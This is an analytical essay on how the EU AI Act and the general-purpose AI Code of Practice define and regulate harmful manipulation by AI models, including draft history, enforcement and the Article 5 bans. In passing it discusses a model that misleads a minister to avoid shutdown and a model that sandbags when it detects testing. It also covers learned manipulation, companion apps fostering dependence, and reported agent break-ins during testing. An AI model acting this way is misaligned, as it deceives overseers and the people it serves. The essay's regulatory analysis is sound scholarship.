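# Harmful manipulation as a systemic risk of AI models: the EU definition, persuasion, personalised targeting and detectability

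## What the EU requires of the most capable AI models

Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers of the most capable AI models agree to assess when they sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Roughly, the concern is that a model that can converse fluently with millions of people could help someone distort what those people believe or do, or could manipulate a few people whose decisions matter a great deal. The July 2025 Code is voluntary, but it is based on a law, the AI Act of 2024, which the EU has been able to enforce against model developers since August 2026.

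The entry on manipulation may not single out the influence that deserves concern, since teachers, advertisers and campaigners also change people's minds. It is also unclear whether anyone at the company or the regulator could tell that a model had met the description. Both doubts depend on the legal rules around the entry, which determine who has to look for the risk and who judges the result.

### Models, systems and systemic risk

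The AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A system is the working product, such as a chatbot app or a tool that sorts job applications. A general-purpose AI model is the trained core inside it, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. According to a recital of the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, OpenAI's o3 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system.

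The relevant duties fall on the provider of the model, the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. But much of what could make a conversation manipulative is in the system built around the model, such as the persona a chatbot is instructed to adopt or the data it holds about the user. The Code narrows this gap a little, because its signatories accept that they should consider the software into which others may foreseeably build their model. A separate part of the Act bans certain manipulative systems outright.

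Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties. The Act bases that term on two definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

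The word "specific" in the Act's definition of systemic risk matters for manipulation. If a small model that anyone can download persuades people about as well as the largest models do, persuasion is hardly specific to the most capable models, and a provider could argue that it is not a systemic risk under the Act, even if its effects are harmful. The Code lists harmful manipulation by name, which appears to rule out this argument. But signatories also agree to interpret the list in light of the Act's definition where there is doubt, so a provider could still make the argument in borderline cases.

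The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the class. Either it has high-impact capabilities, judged by technical tools and benchmarks, or the Commission (the EU's executive body) designates it as equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. A single chip doing a thousand trillion such steps a second would need about three centuries to reach that total. A provider may contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

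The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the number of companies building such models at a handful. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of that part of the Code, they warned that the compute threshold might soon stop singling out the most capable models. Estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update it. The consolidated text of July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25.

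The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four duties for a provider in this class. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article does not mention manipulation. Providers that want to know which systemic risks to test for have to look elsewhere, and most look to the Code.

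### The Code and its signatories

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns models with systemic risk. The Code's named drafters are Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, who chaired three working groups, and six vice-chairs. The Commission appointed them as independent experts, and they drafted the Code over nine months, taking comments from providers, civil society and other specialists. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, then confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

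The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter is optional for companies that neither build nor intend to build a model with systemic risk, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Several signatories are smaller firms, and the list does not show which of them signed the chapter.

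Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not among the Code's signatories. Meta had announced its refusal before the first companies signed, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported. Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk that reaches the EU market, whether or not it has signed. A non-signatory has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", but it doesn't have to adopt the Code's list of risks. It might reach the same list independently, or it might decide that manipulation is someone else's responsibility and defend that position if the Commission asks.

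The Commission says that providers who sign the Code will have less paperwork and more legal certainty, but signing does not give them immunity. Under Article 55, a provider gets the stronger benefit of a formal presumption of conformity only by complying with a harmonised European standard. Until one exists, providers can use the Code to show that they comply. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but the text does not guarantee a lower one.

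### From naming a risk to releasing a model

Signatories must always assess four "specified" systemic risks:

- helping people to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, which covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour.

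For other risks, such as those to public mental health or the environment, the provider first works out whether the risk is systemic for its model. It skips that step for the four specified risks. Manipulation therefore has the same procedural status as nerve agents, even though it is much harder to say what a bad result would look like for manipulation.

Before assessing the model, the provider writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that sets out how it will manage risk and how much risk it will accept. The provider then begins an assessment cycle, which it must complete at least once before putting the model on the market.

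After identifying the risk, the provider writes scenarios that describe how it could lead to harm. A manipulation scenario might involve a contractor who runs thousands of chatbot accounts in the weeks before a referendum. The provider also gathers background evidence, such as research literature and interviews with vulnerable groups, and tests the model. It then uses the scenarios and test results to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The Code allows this estimate to be a probability distribution or a one-word score such as "moderate".

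Next, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must use risk tiers, which are measurable levels of model capability that it has defined in advance, and leave a safety margin for testing errors. If the risk is too high, the provider withholds the model or adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests or opening access in stages, and then repeats the cycle.

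The provider reports all of this in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report contains the provider's argument that the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that argument would fail. It also contains evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Providers must update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They have to publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate the risk.

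The provider sets the tiers, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. Martino Lena objects to this arrangement in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). Lena argues that the AI Office enforces against definitions it has little power over, while companies decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing without having to disclose that these are decisions. The objection seems fair for all four risks and is probably strongest for manipulation. In biology or cybersecurity, an outsider can at least ask whether the model helped with a task that an expert recognises as dangerous, but an outsider reading a persuasive conversation has no comparable test to apply.

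After release, providers must monitor how people use the model. They must also give independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Providers must report serious incidents too. The deadline is 10 days after learning that their model was involved in a death, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. These categories suit a chatbot that talks one user into self-harm much better than a slow shift in the opinions of a million voters, which would count only if it infringed EU obligations protecting fundamental rights.

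### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers have until August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply.

The Commission can now demand documents and information and evaluate a model itself. If its evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, it can ask the provider for mitigation measures under *Article 93* of the AI Act. The same article lets it ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before the Commission makes any of these requests, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers there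 binding. Under *Article 101*, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They apply to providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently, refuse access or supply misleading information.

Enforcement may be limited more by staffing than by law. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect. The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

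When enforcement began, EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) listed harmful manipulation among the large-scale harms that the rules address. The steps taken since then have concerned other subjects. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organisations during testing that summer, followed in October. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that these requests concerned security, external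 evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

According to a Bloomberg report relayed in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies over the break-ins by 6 December 2026. Officially, it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. No enforcement step made public by that date concerned manipulation. This is weak evidence about how seriously the Commission takes the risk, since a regulator four months into its powers will naturally start with incidents that companies have already admitted. But it does mean that nobody outside the AI Office yet knows what it would accept as an adequate assessment of manipulation, or what it would fine companies for.

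### Words for influence

Several everyday words for influence overlap. Persuasion is any attempt to change what people believe or do by communicating with them, such as a car dealer's sales talk. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the buyer can examine, such as the car's service record. Philosophers dispute the exact definition of manipulation, but it bypasses or corrupts the buyer's reasoning, as when the dealer makes a nervous parent feel too guilty to consider the price. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and a true statement can do it. For example, the dealer might say that a car has had "only one owner" when that owner rented it out to hundreds of drivers. Coercion uses threats, such as refusing to return the keys of the buyer's old car until the buyer signs. A nudge changes how the options appear while leaving them all open, as when the dealer parks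 the safest model nearest the door.

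## How the Code of Practice defines harmful manipulation

The Code of Practice describes harmful manipulation in Appendix 1.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The risk comes from "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets are either large numbers of people or those who make high-stakes decisions, and the means are persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The risk includes significantly improving these capabilities, particularly in multi-turn interactions, where a model can adapt to each reply, and where people "are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect such influence". According to the Code, these capabilities could damage democracy and people's fundamental rights, for example through "exploitation based on protected characteristics".

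The Code's glossary defines deception, but not manipulation, persuasion, distortion or targeting. Signatories also agree to weigh the probability and severity of harm in doubtful cases. A provider therefore has much to interpret before it can design a test.

### Enabling a distortion

The Code's entries on weapons and cyberattacks also begin with "enabling", and both mention malicious actors whose work a model might make easier. The manipulation entry doesn't mention malicious actors. In all three cases the provider has to consider what its model makes possible, even if nobody has yet used the model that way, for example to run a propaganda campaign.

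The phrase "significantly enhancing capabilities" presumably excludes a campaign that used a model only to proofread its leaflets, but it leaves open what the provider should compare the model with. Without the new model, a propagandist might have used no AI at all, last year's model, or a free one. The word "specific" in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk raises a similar problem. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, reluctantly conclude that the most advanced models must raise the level of risk significantly above that of less advanced ones. A provider following that approach would compare its new model with older models and might find no added risk. If it compared the model with a human copywriter instead, it might find that the model did add risk.

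The word "distortion" separates the risk from ordinary campaigning. Suppose a health ministry uses a chatbot to persuade a million hesitant parents to vaccinate their children against measles, and the chatbot gives them accurate figures. The campaign is strategic and uses persuasion on a large population, and it falls outside the definition only because it distorts nothing. Now suppose the chatbot works out what each parent fears most and tells a true but frightening story to match. The parents' beliefs about measles become more accurate, but their reasoning gets worse. The Code is compatible with reading "distortion" as interfering with how people reason, which would cover this campaign, or as moving beliefs away from the truth, which would not.

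The drafters had no agreed test for telling harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Researchers disagree about how to separate the two, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by an international group of experts. The review therefore also discusses persuasion that some people regard as neutral or beneficial.

The Code is similarly broad, because its sentence on capabilities doesn't mention distortion. A health ministry or an anti-vaccine group could use a model that persuades well, so it makes sense for a provider to measure the skill itself. But a high score would show only that someone could use the model to manipulate people. The second and third drafts said that such capabilities also have beneficial uses and don't necessarily make a model a systemic risk, but the final recitals leave this out.

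### Whose behaviour or beliefs

The definition covers distortion of either behaviour or beliefs, so it would include the case of a voter who comes to believe that officials rigged the last election but votes as before. It doesn't mention feelings or preferences. A campaign that makes young people find politics tedious might not change their beliefs, and might not change their behaviour until they stay at home on polling day. A provider could probably treat staying at home as a change in behaviour, but would have to predict it from a shift in mood.

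The Code gives no number for "large populations" and no list of "high-stakes decision-makers". The latter presumably include defence ministers and central bankers, and perhaps jurors. A manipulator could cause large-scale harm through either group, by influencing many people slightly or by influencing a few people whose decisions affect many others. The same appendix also lists "asymmetric impact", where a few actors or events cause disproportionate damage, as a feature that contributes to systemic risk.

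It is harder to tell whether the entry covers groups of intermediate size, such as three thousand voters in a marginal constituency, the speakers of a small language or the staff of one newspaper. It clearly does not cover a single ordinary person. If a chatbot persuades one lonely user to stop taking medication, the case is relevant here only as a sign of what the model might do to many others.

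Even a large number of victims might not be enough, because the entry concerns distortion "by targeting" a population. If a companion app gradually drew a million users into false beliefs about their families, and nobody at the company intended this, it is doubtful that anyone would have targeted those users.

### Whose strategy

It is also unclear whether any distortion by the companion app would be "strategic". The clearest case of strategic distortion is misuse, for example by a contractor who instructs a model to spread a rumour before a referendum. A company that trains its chatbot to keep people talking also has a strategy, but any distortion may be a by-product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies in which products optimised for engagement, such as some AI companions, fostered dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. One could argue that the distortion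 is part of the company's plan if flattering a user's delusions keeps the user online. A provider could reply that the company was pursuing subscriptions and did not plan to influence anyone's beliefs.

The strategy could also be the model's own. A model that had acquired its own goals might mislead a minister to avoid being shut down, with no human behind the attempt. Whether the entry covers this affects what a provider has to test. A provider assessing misuse mainly needs to know what the model can do when someone instructs it to manipulate, but assessing the model's own conduct requires knowing what it tends to do without being asked.

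Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk. The model capabilities it lists include "capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive", and the model propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, include a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways", with manipulation and deception as the examples. The drafters took these sources into account when they compiled the list of specified risks, which supports a reading that includes the model's own strategy.

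The manipulation entry mentions only capabilities, and "enabling" is an odd verb for something the model does on its own. The entry in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was more explicit. It included "the propensity of models to manipulate" and applied "irrespective of the intention" of whoever built or deployed the system. A lawyer could argue that the drafters removed these phrases to confine the entry to human misuse. But the drafters may equally have thought the first phrase redundant, since Appendix 1.3 already covered propensities.

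The loss-of-control entry partly fills the gap because it names deception as a possible source of that risk. A model that deceives its developers about its abilities easily fits that entry. A model that manipulates the public for its own ends might fit neither entry if "strategic" refers only to people. Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter according to its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, so the broader reading of "strategic" is probably better. But the wording gives some support to a provider that tests only for misuse.

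*Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of whether existing benchmarks cover the Code's risks, faced the same gap. The Code doesn't connect the four specified risks to particular capabilities and propensities, so the study drew its own connections. It treated misalignment, a model's divergence from human well-being, as the root cause of harmful manipulation, and the ability to produce deepfakes as an amplifier of the risk. A provider that started from the word "enabling" would probably look first at the human propagandist instead.

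### Persuasion, deception and personalised targeting

The entry's three means of manipulation are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, which are rather different kinds of thing. Persuasion is very broad, and deception is one way to persuade. Personalised targeting is a way of choosing an audience or a message, and it need not distort anything. For example, a council that sends new residents the address of their polling station has targeted them without misleading anyone.

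The list leaves out some forms of influence. A person who blackmails a minister with a model's help affects a high-stakes decision-maker's behaviour, but a threat counts as persuasion only if the word covers every attempt to influence someone by communicating. Flooding a forum with noise so that nobody can find a true report is also hard to classify. The entry has no "for example" before the three means, so a strict reader could treat the list as complete.

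The sentence on capabilities repeats the list with "and" instead of "or". It seems unlikely that this is meant to require a model to enhance all three capabilities, since any one of the means is enough in the opening sentence. Under the glossary, "including", and by extension "includes", introduces a minimum set to which other items may be added. Every provider must therefore consider enhanced capabilities, but there may be other ways of enabling a distortion.

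The glossary defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". This doesn't require an intention to mislead. A chatbot that gave every user the wrong closing time for polling stations because of an error in its training data would arguably meet the definition, though in ordinary English this would be a mistake rather than deception. The word "strategic" in the manipulation entry probably excludes such errors, so it matters even more whose strategy counts. The glossary's example of deception is a model that notices it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, which is more relevant to loss of control than to voters.

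### Why the influence need not be hidden

The phrase about people who can't detect the influence describes a case of special concern, not a condition of the definition, because it follows the word "particularly". A park rule might say, "Keep dogs on leads. This includes puppies, particularly near the lake and where children are playing." A puppy elsewhere in the park would still need a lead, and so would an adult dog.

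The manipulation entry has the same structure. It starts with the general risk, adds that enhanced capabilities are included, and then singles out multi-turn interactions and undetected influence. The entry still covers a chatbot that announces that a political party is paying for it and then misleads two million voters over a series of conversations. It also covers a forged video that people watch once, without any conversation.

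*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which grades nine AI developers, wrongly treats hiddenness as essential to harmful manipulation. Its short description refers to shifting people's behaviour or beliefs "without their noticing it happen", but the Code doesn't require this. A tester who relied on that description could ignore the party's chatbot because it had introduced itself honestly. The description also leaves out deception and personalised targeting.

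The Code doesn't make clear whether its special concern applies to conversations and hidden influence separately or only when they occur together, but this matters little because neither is necessary to meet the definition. The difference between "unaware of" and "cannot reasonably detect" matters more. A user who scrolls past a label saying that a message comes from an AI is unaware of it but could have detected it. Another user may suspect every chatbot of trying to sell something and still be unable to tell when one is. The Code also doesn't specify whether "reasonably" refers to what an average adult could detect or to what the actual target could, who might be a child or a person with dementia. Nor is it clear what the person would have to detect, since "such influence" might refer to the presence of an AI, its persuasive aim or its use of personal data.

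The entry refers to protected characteristics in its closing sentence, which describes what the capabilities "could" do. The reference is therefore an example of possible damage, and a provider can't dismiss the risk on the grounds that its model treats every group alike. EU equality law protects characteristics such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. It doesn't generally protect people for being lonely, bereaved or in debt, though a manipulator may find these at least as useful. A large fraud aimed at people in debt would still fall within the entry, even though the entry doesn't specifically mention them.

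### How the wording changed

The drafters published three drafts before the final text, on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They rewrote the manipulation entry each time.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the risk | Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
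| Distortion of | Not specified | Public discourse, knowledge and behaviour | Behaviour | Behaviour or beliefs |
| Harm | Risks to democratic values and human rights | Risks to fundamental rights or democratic values | Significant harm on a large scale, caused or reasonably likely | Could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights |
| High-stakes decision-makers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
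| Personalised targeting | No | No | No | Yes |
| Model's own propensity | No | No | Yes | No |
| Large-scale fraud | No | No | Yes | No |
| Undetected influence | No | No | No explicit mention | Special concern |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed large-scale persuasion as a risk in its own right, alongside manipulation and disinformation. Its examples included "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", which could happen simply because millions of people get answers from the same chatbot. The draft also said that systemic risks in general could be overt or covert, intentional or unintentional, and driven by a state, an autonomous AI agent or no identifiable actor. None of this is binding now, but it suggests that the drafters did not initially assume that manipulation must be hidden or planned by a person.

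The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* no longer listed persuasion as a risk in itself, only as one of the capabilities behind the risk. The entry now covered "coordinated and sophisticated manipulation campaigns" and interference in elections. This was closer to what is usually meant by an influence operation, and less likely to cover unplanned harm.

The third draft looked much more like a legal test, and part of it resembled the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems. The distortion had to cause people to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken", and it had to cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm on a large scale. A researcher could examine the effect on decisions by comparing people who had talked to the model with people who hadn't. Showing that the harm was likely would be much harder, especially before release.

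The same draft also contained a guide with a broader test. It treated the risk as present unless the provider could rule out, beyond reasonable doubt, that the model would enable a system to use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Almost any fluent chatbot can deceive someone if its operator instructs it to, so nearly every advanced model would have carried the risk under the guide, while few could have been shown to meet the test of large-scale harm.

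The final text adds references to beliefs, large populations and the three means of influence, as well as the phrase about detection. It also restores the reference to democracy that the third draft had left out and changes "targeted distortion" to "strategic distortion". High-stakes decision-makers and protected characteristics were already in the third draft. The drafters removed the test, the guide, large-scale fraud, the model's propensity to manipulate and the clause that made intention irrelevant. Fraud that reaches many people probably still qualifies as deception of a large population. Removing propensity and the intention clause is more significant, because it leaves room to argue that the definition requires a human strategist.

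The earlier drafts came with notes explaining the changes, but the final appendix has none, so we can only guess the reasons for these deletions. The deletions mean that a provider no longer needs evidence of likely mass harm before it treats manipulation as a risk. They also leave it with less guidance for deciding how much manipulation is too much.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, still uses the old wording. It describes the risk as a targeted distortion of behaviour "causing significant harm on a large scale". A footnote explains that the third draft was the latest version at the time. A reader who took this description for the current definition would look for a level of harm that the entry no longer requires and overlook changes in belief. The summary also leaves out decision-makers,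 which makes them look like a later addition.

### Whether the entry covers enough

In *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025), the European Partnership for Democracy welcomes the reference to democratic processes but calls the framing "too vague". It wants the Code to name concrete threats, such as synthetic phone calls that discourage people from voting, invented stories about candidates and forged election records. It also proposes a separate risk category for civic discourse and elections, modelled on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It complains that only 11% of drafting participants represented civil society and that it is unclear how their comments affected the text.

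Appendix 1.1 lists democratic processes among the examples that signatories must draw upon, so the organisation is wrong to claim that the Code mentions risks to democracy only under harmful manipulation. Its complaint about vagueness is stronger. One provider could write a scenario about a faked call from a candidate and another about a chatbot that flatters an official, and both could claim to have covered the entry without testing anything in common.

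Project DISCO, an industry policy blog, also finds the wording of "harmful manipulation" too broad, but it would prefer a narrower entry. It argues that nobody can reasonably assess the risk at the model level unless the Code links it to instances of manipulation specific to high-impact capabilities. A longer list of election threats wouldn't resolve this objection, because the effect of a synthetic phone call on turnout depends on the voice software, the list of numbers and the people who answer, as well as on the model that wrote the script. More examples would help providers write comparable scenarios, but providers would still need a way to isolate the model's contribution.

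Other critics argue that the entry has to cover too much because the Code's other mandatory risks omit so much. The first two drafts listed large-scale discrimination as a separate risk, and the third removed it. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from a digital rights group, pointed out that the AI Act mentions bias, discrimination and privacy when it describes systemic risks, while the draft's selected risks included none of them. In March 2025, some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act objected that the third draft made assessment of various risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, which they had never intended.

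The final text didn't restore discrimination to the list. Hacker and colleagues observe that the four specified risks barely refer to fundamental rights, except to a very limited extent under harmful manipulation. The clause on protected characteristics may be all that is left of the discrimination entry, and it covers only some forms of discrimination. For example, a model can discriminate against job applicants by ranking them unfairly, without any attempt to influence what they believe or do.

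The drafters responded to this in March 2025, when their notes to the third draft described some of the omitted risks as serious but better addressed through other laws, including the EU's data protection regulation and the Digital Services Act. The final Code also requires signatories to consider risks beyond the four specified ones. Appendix 1.1 covers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and public mental health, and risks from false content. The third draft had listed such risks "for potential consideration", whereas signatories to the final version "will draw upon" the examples when they compile their list of possible risks.

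This is a good answer to the charge that the Code ignores those risks, but providers must assess manipulation, whereas they decide for themselves whether each of the other risks is systemic for their model. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers and the AI Office will consistently take those risks up. If a party had arranged for the chatbot to give everyone the wrong closing time for polling stations to keep its opponents at home, the provider would have to assess the risk as harmful manipulation. If the error was an accident, the provider could consider the risk under false content or democratic processes and conclude that it wasn't systemic, even though the same voters would arrive too late.

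## The AI Act's ban on manipulative AI systems

Under the Code of Practice, providers should manage the risk of manipulation, but Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and national authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than double the maximum fine for breaching the rules on general-purpose models.

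Two of the bans in Article 5 concern manipulation. The broader one, Article 5(1)(a), forbids anyone to supply or use an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

- the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique;
- the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect;
- it does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
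- they therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- the result is significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to be.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission understands each condition. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission argues that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, but it interprets several conditions fairly broadly itself.

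### The technique

Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness. The European Commission's examples include spoken messages hidden under other sounds and images that flash too quickly for a viewer to notice.

The Commission considers a technique purposefully manipulative if it is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. Such techniques typically exploit a bias or a personal weakness. For example, a system might play background audio that makes users anxious, or tailor its messages to an individual's vulnerabilities.

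The Commission thinks a system can manipulate people "purposefully" even if no human intends it to. The system may learn to manipulate because its training data contain many examples of manipulation, or because the people who rate its answers during training reward it. The guidelines exclude manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions. It is hard to see how an authority would tell incidental manipulation from learned manipulation, and a court might read "purposefully" more literally than the Commission does. Still, the guidelines are clearer about whose purpose counts than the Code is about whose strategy counts.

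Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. A chatbot that sometimes produces false information would usually fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and added safeguards, and if it is neither intended nor used for sensitive purposes such as health advice or elections.

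According to *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the ban also covers techniques that people know about but cannot control or resist. For example, a man may know that a betting app offers him a bonus whenever he tries to close his account, and still place the bet. The Commission accepts this reading and describes manipulation as covert "in most cases", so a technique can fall under the ban without being hidden.

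### How much "subliminal" should cover

An earlier draft of the ban mentioned only subliminal techniques. Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, argued that the usual scientific meaning of the term was too narrow for the ban. In psychology, a subliminal stimulus is strong enough to affect what a person does but too weak for the person to notice. The Commission had given a hypothetical example of such a stimulus, an inaudible sound in a lorry cab that makes the driver drive for longer than is safe.

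Subliminal stimuli don't seem very powerful. Their effects tend to disappear within a tenth of a second, and the stimuli seem to trigger an action only in people who already intended to take it. People differ in what they can perceive, and the same person notices less when tired, so a tester can't show that a stimulus is subliminal for everyone.

More seriously, the narrow meaning leaves out most of the techniques that worry people. Bermúdez and colleagues give the example of Uber, which discouraged drivers from ending their shifts by telling them how close they were to an arbitrary earnings target, such as $6 short of $40. The drivers could read the whole message but might not have noticed how it made logging off feel like a loss.

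The paper therefore proposes calling a technique subliminal if the person is likely to remain unaware of any one of the following: the attempt to influence them, how it works, or its effect on their decisions, values or beliefs. The Commission's guidelines describe subliminal techniques in very similar terms, although most of their examples involve stimuli too faint or brief to notice.

One could object that this definition covers far too much, since few people can explain how a good advertisement or a good teacher's story influences them. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that many AI systems don't influence decisions at all, and that a technique has to produce the unawareness predictably. They also point out that the Act bans subliminal techniques only when they distort behaviour in harmful ways. This last reply seems right, but it means that the definition does little to separate good influence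 from bad. That distinction depends almost entirely on the conditions about distortion and harm, which are the hardest to prove.

The broad definition also does not fully fit the recital. The paper takes people who are aware but unable to resist to be those who know about the attempt but not how it works or what effects it has. The man with the betting app may understand all of this and bet anyway. The final Act deals with his case better, because legislators added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques after the draft that the paper discusses. Since that addition, the exact meaning of "subliminal" has mattered less.

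### Behaviour and informed decisions

The European Commission bases its reading of "material distortion" on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. The effect on behaviour must be substantial. To make an informed decision, a person has to understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. The Court of Justice has held in a consumer case that accurate information can also mislead if a company presents it in a distorting way. The chatbot that matched a true but frightening measles story to each parent's worst fear might therefore meet this condition, though an authority would struggle to find the harm.

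The guidelines also mention opinions and beliefs, which a technique can distort as a person reaches a decision. But the Act refers only to behaviour, so a changed belief is not enough for the ban to apply if the person never acts on it.

Read literally, the Act requires the technique to cause a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. Under the Commission's looser interpretation, an authority would have to show only that the technique was likely or able to have this effect, given the circumstances, the relevant science and what is known about the system's influence on real users. The authority would normally consider the effect on an average member of the group that the system targeted, but could consider a specific individual where the manipulation is highly personalised.

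### Significant harm

The main types of harm the European Commission recognises here are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Whether a harm is significant depends on its severity, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. According to *Recital 29*, harms may build up over time, and the company need not have intended them.

Two of the Commission's examples show how this condition can decide whether the ban applies. In one, a well-being chatbot pushes users to exercise excessively without rest or water, which could give some of them heart attacks. The ban applies if the provider failed to take suitable precautions, even if it meant well. In the other, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban doesn't apply, because the users suffer only temporary discomfort and their health improves. Article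 5 therefore doesn't protect people from manipulation as such, and a smoker who resents the hidden messages would have to rely on another law.

It is unclear how damage to democracy fits into this scheme. The Commission mentions broader societal harms only as a factor that may compound harm to individuals. Manipulating someone's vote can harm society without obviously harming that person's health or finances.

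### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their particular social or economic circumstances. It has the same conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. It also doesn't require the system to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, because, as the European Commission explains, their vulnerabilities already reduce that ability. The Commission's examples include an AI toy that praises a child for climbing furniture and an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans.

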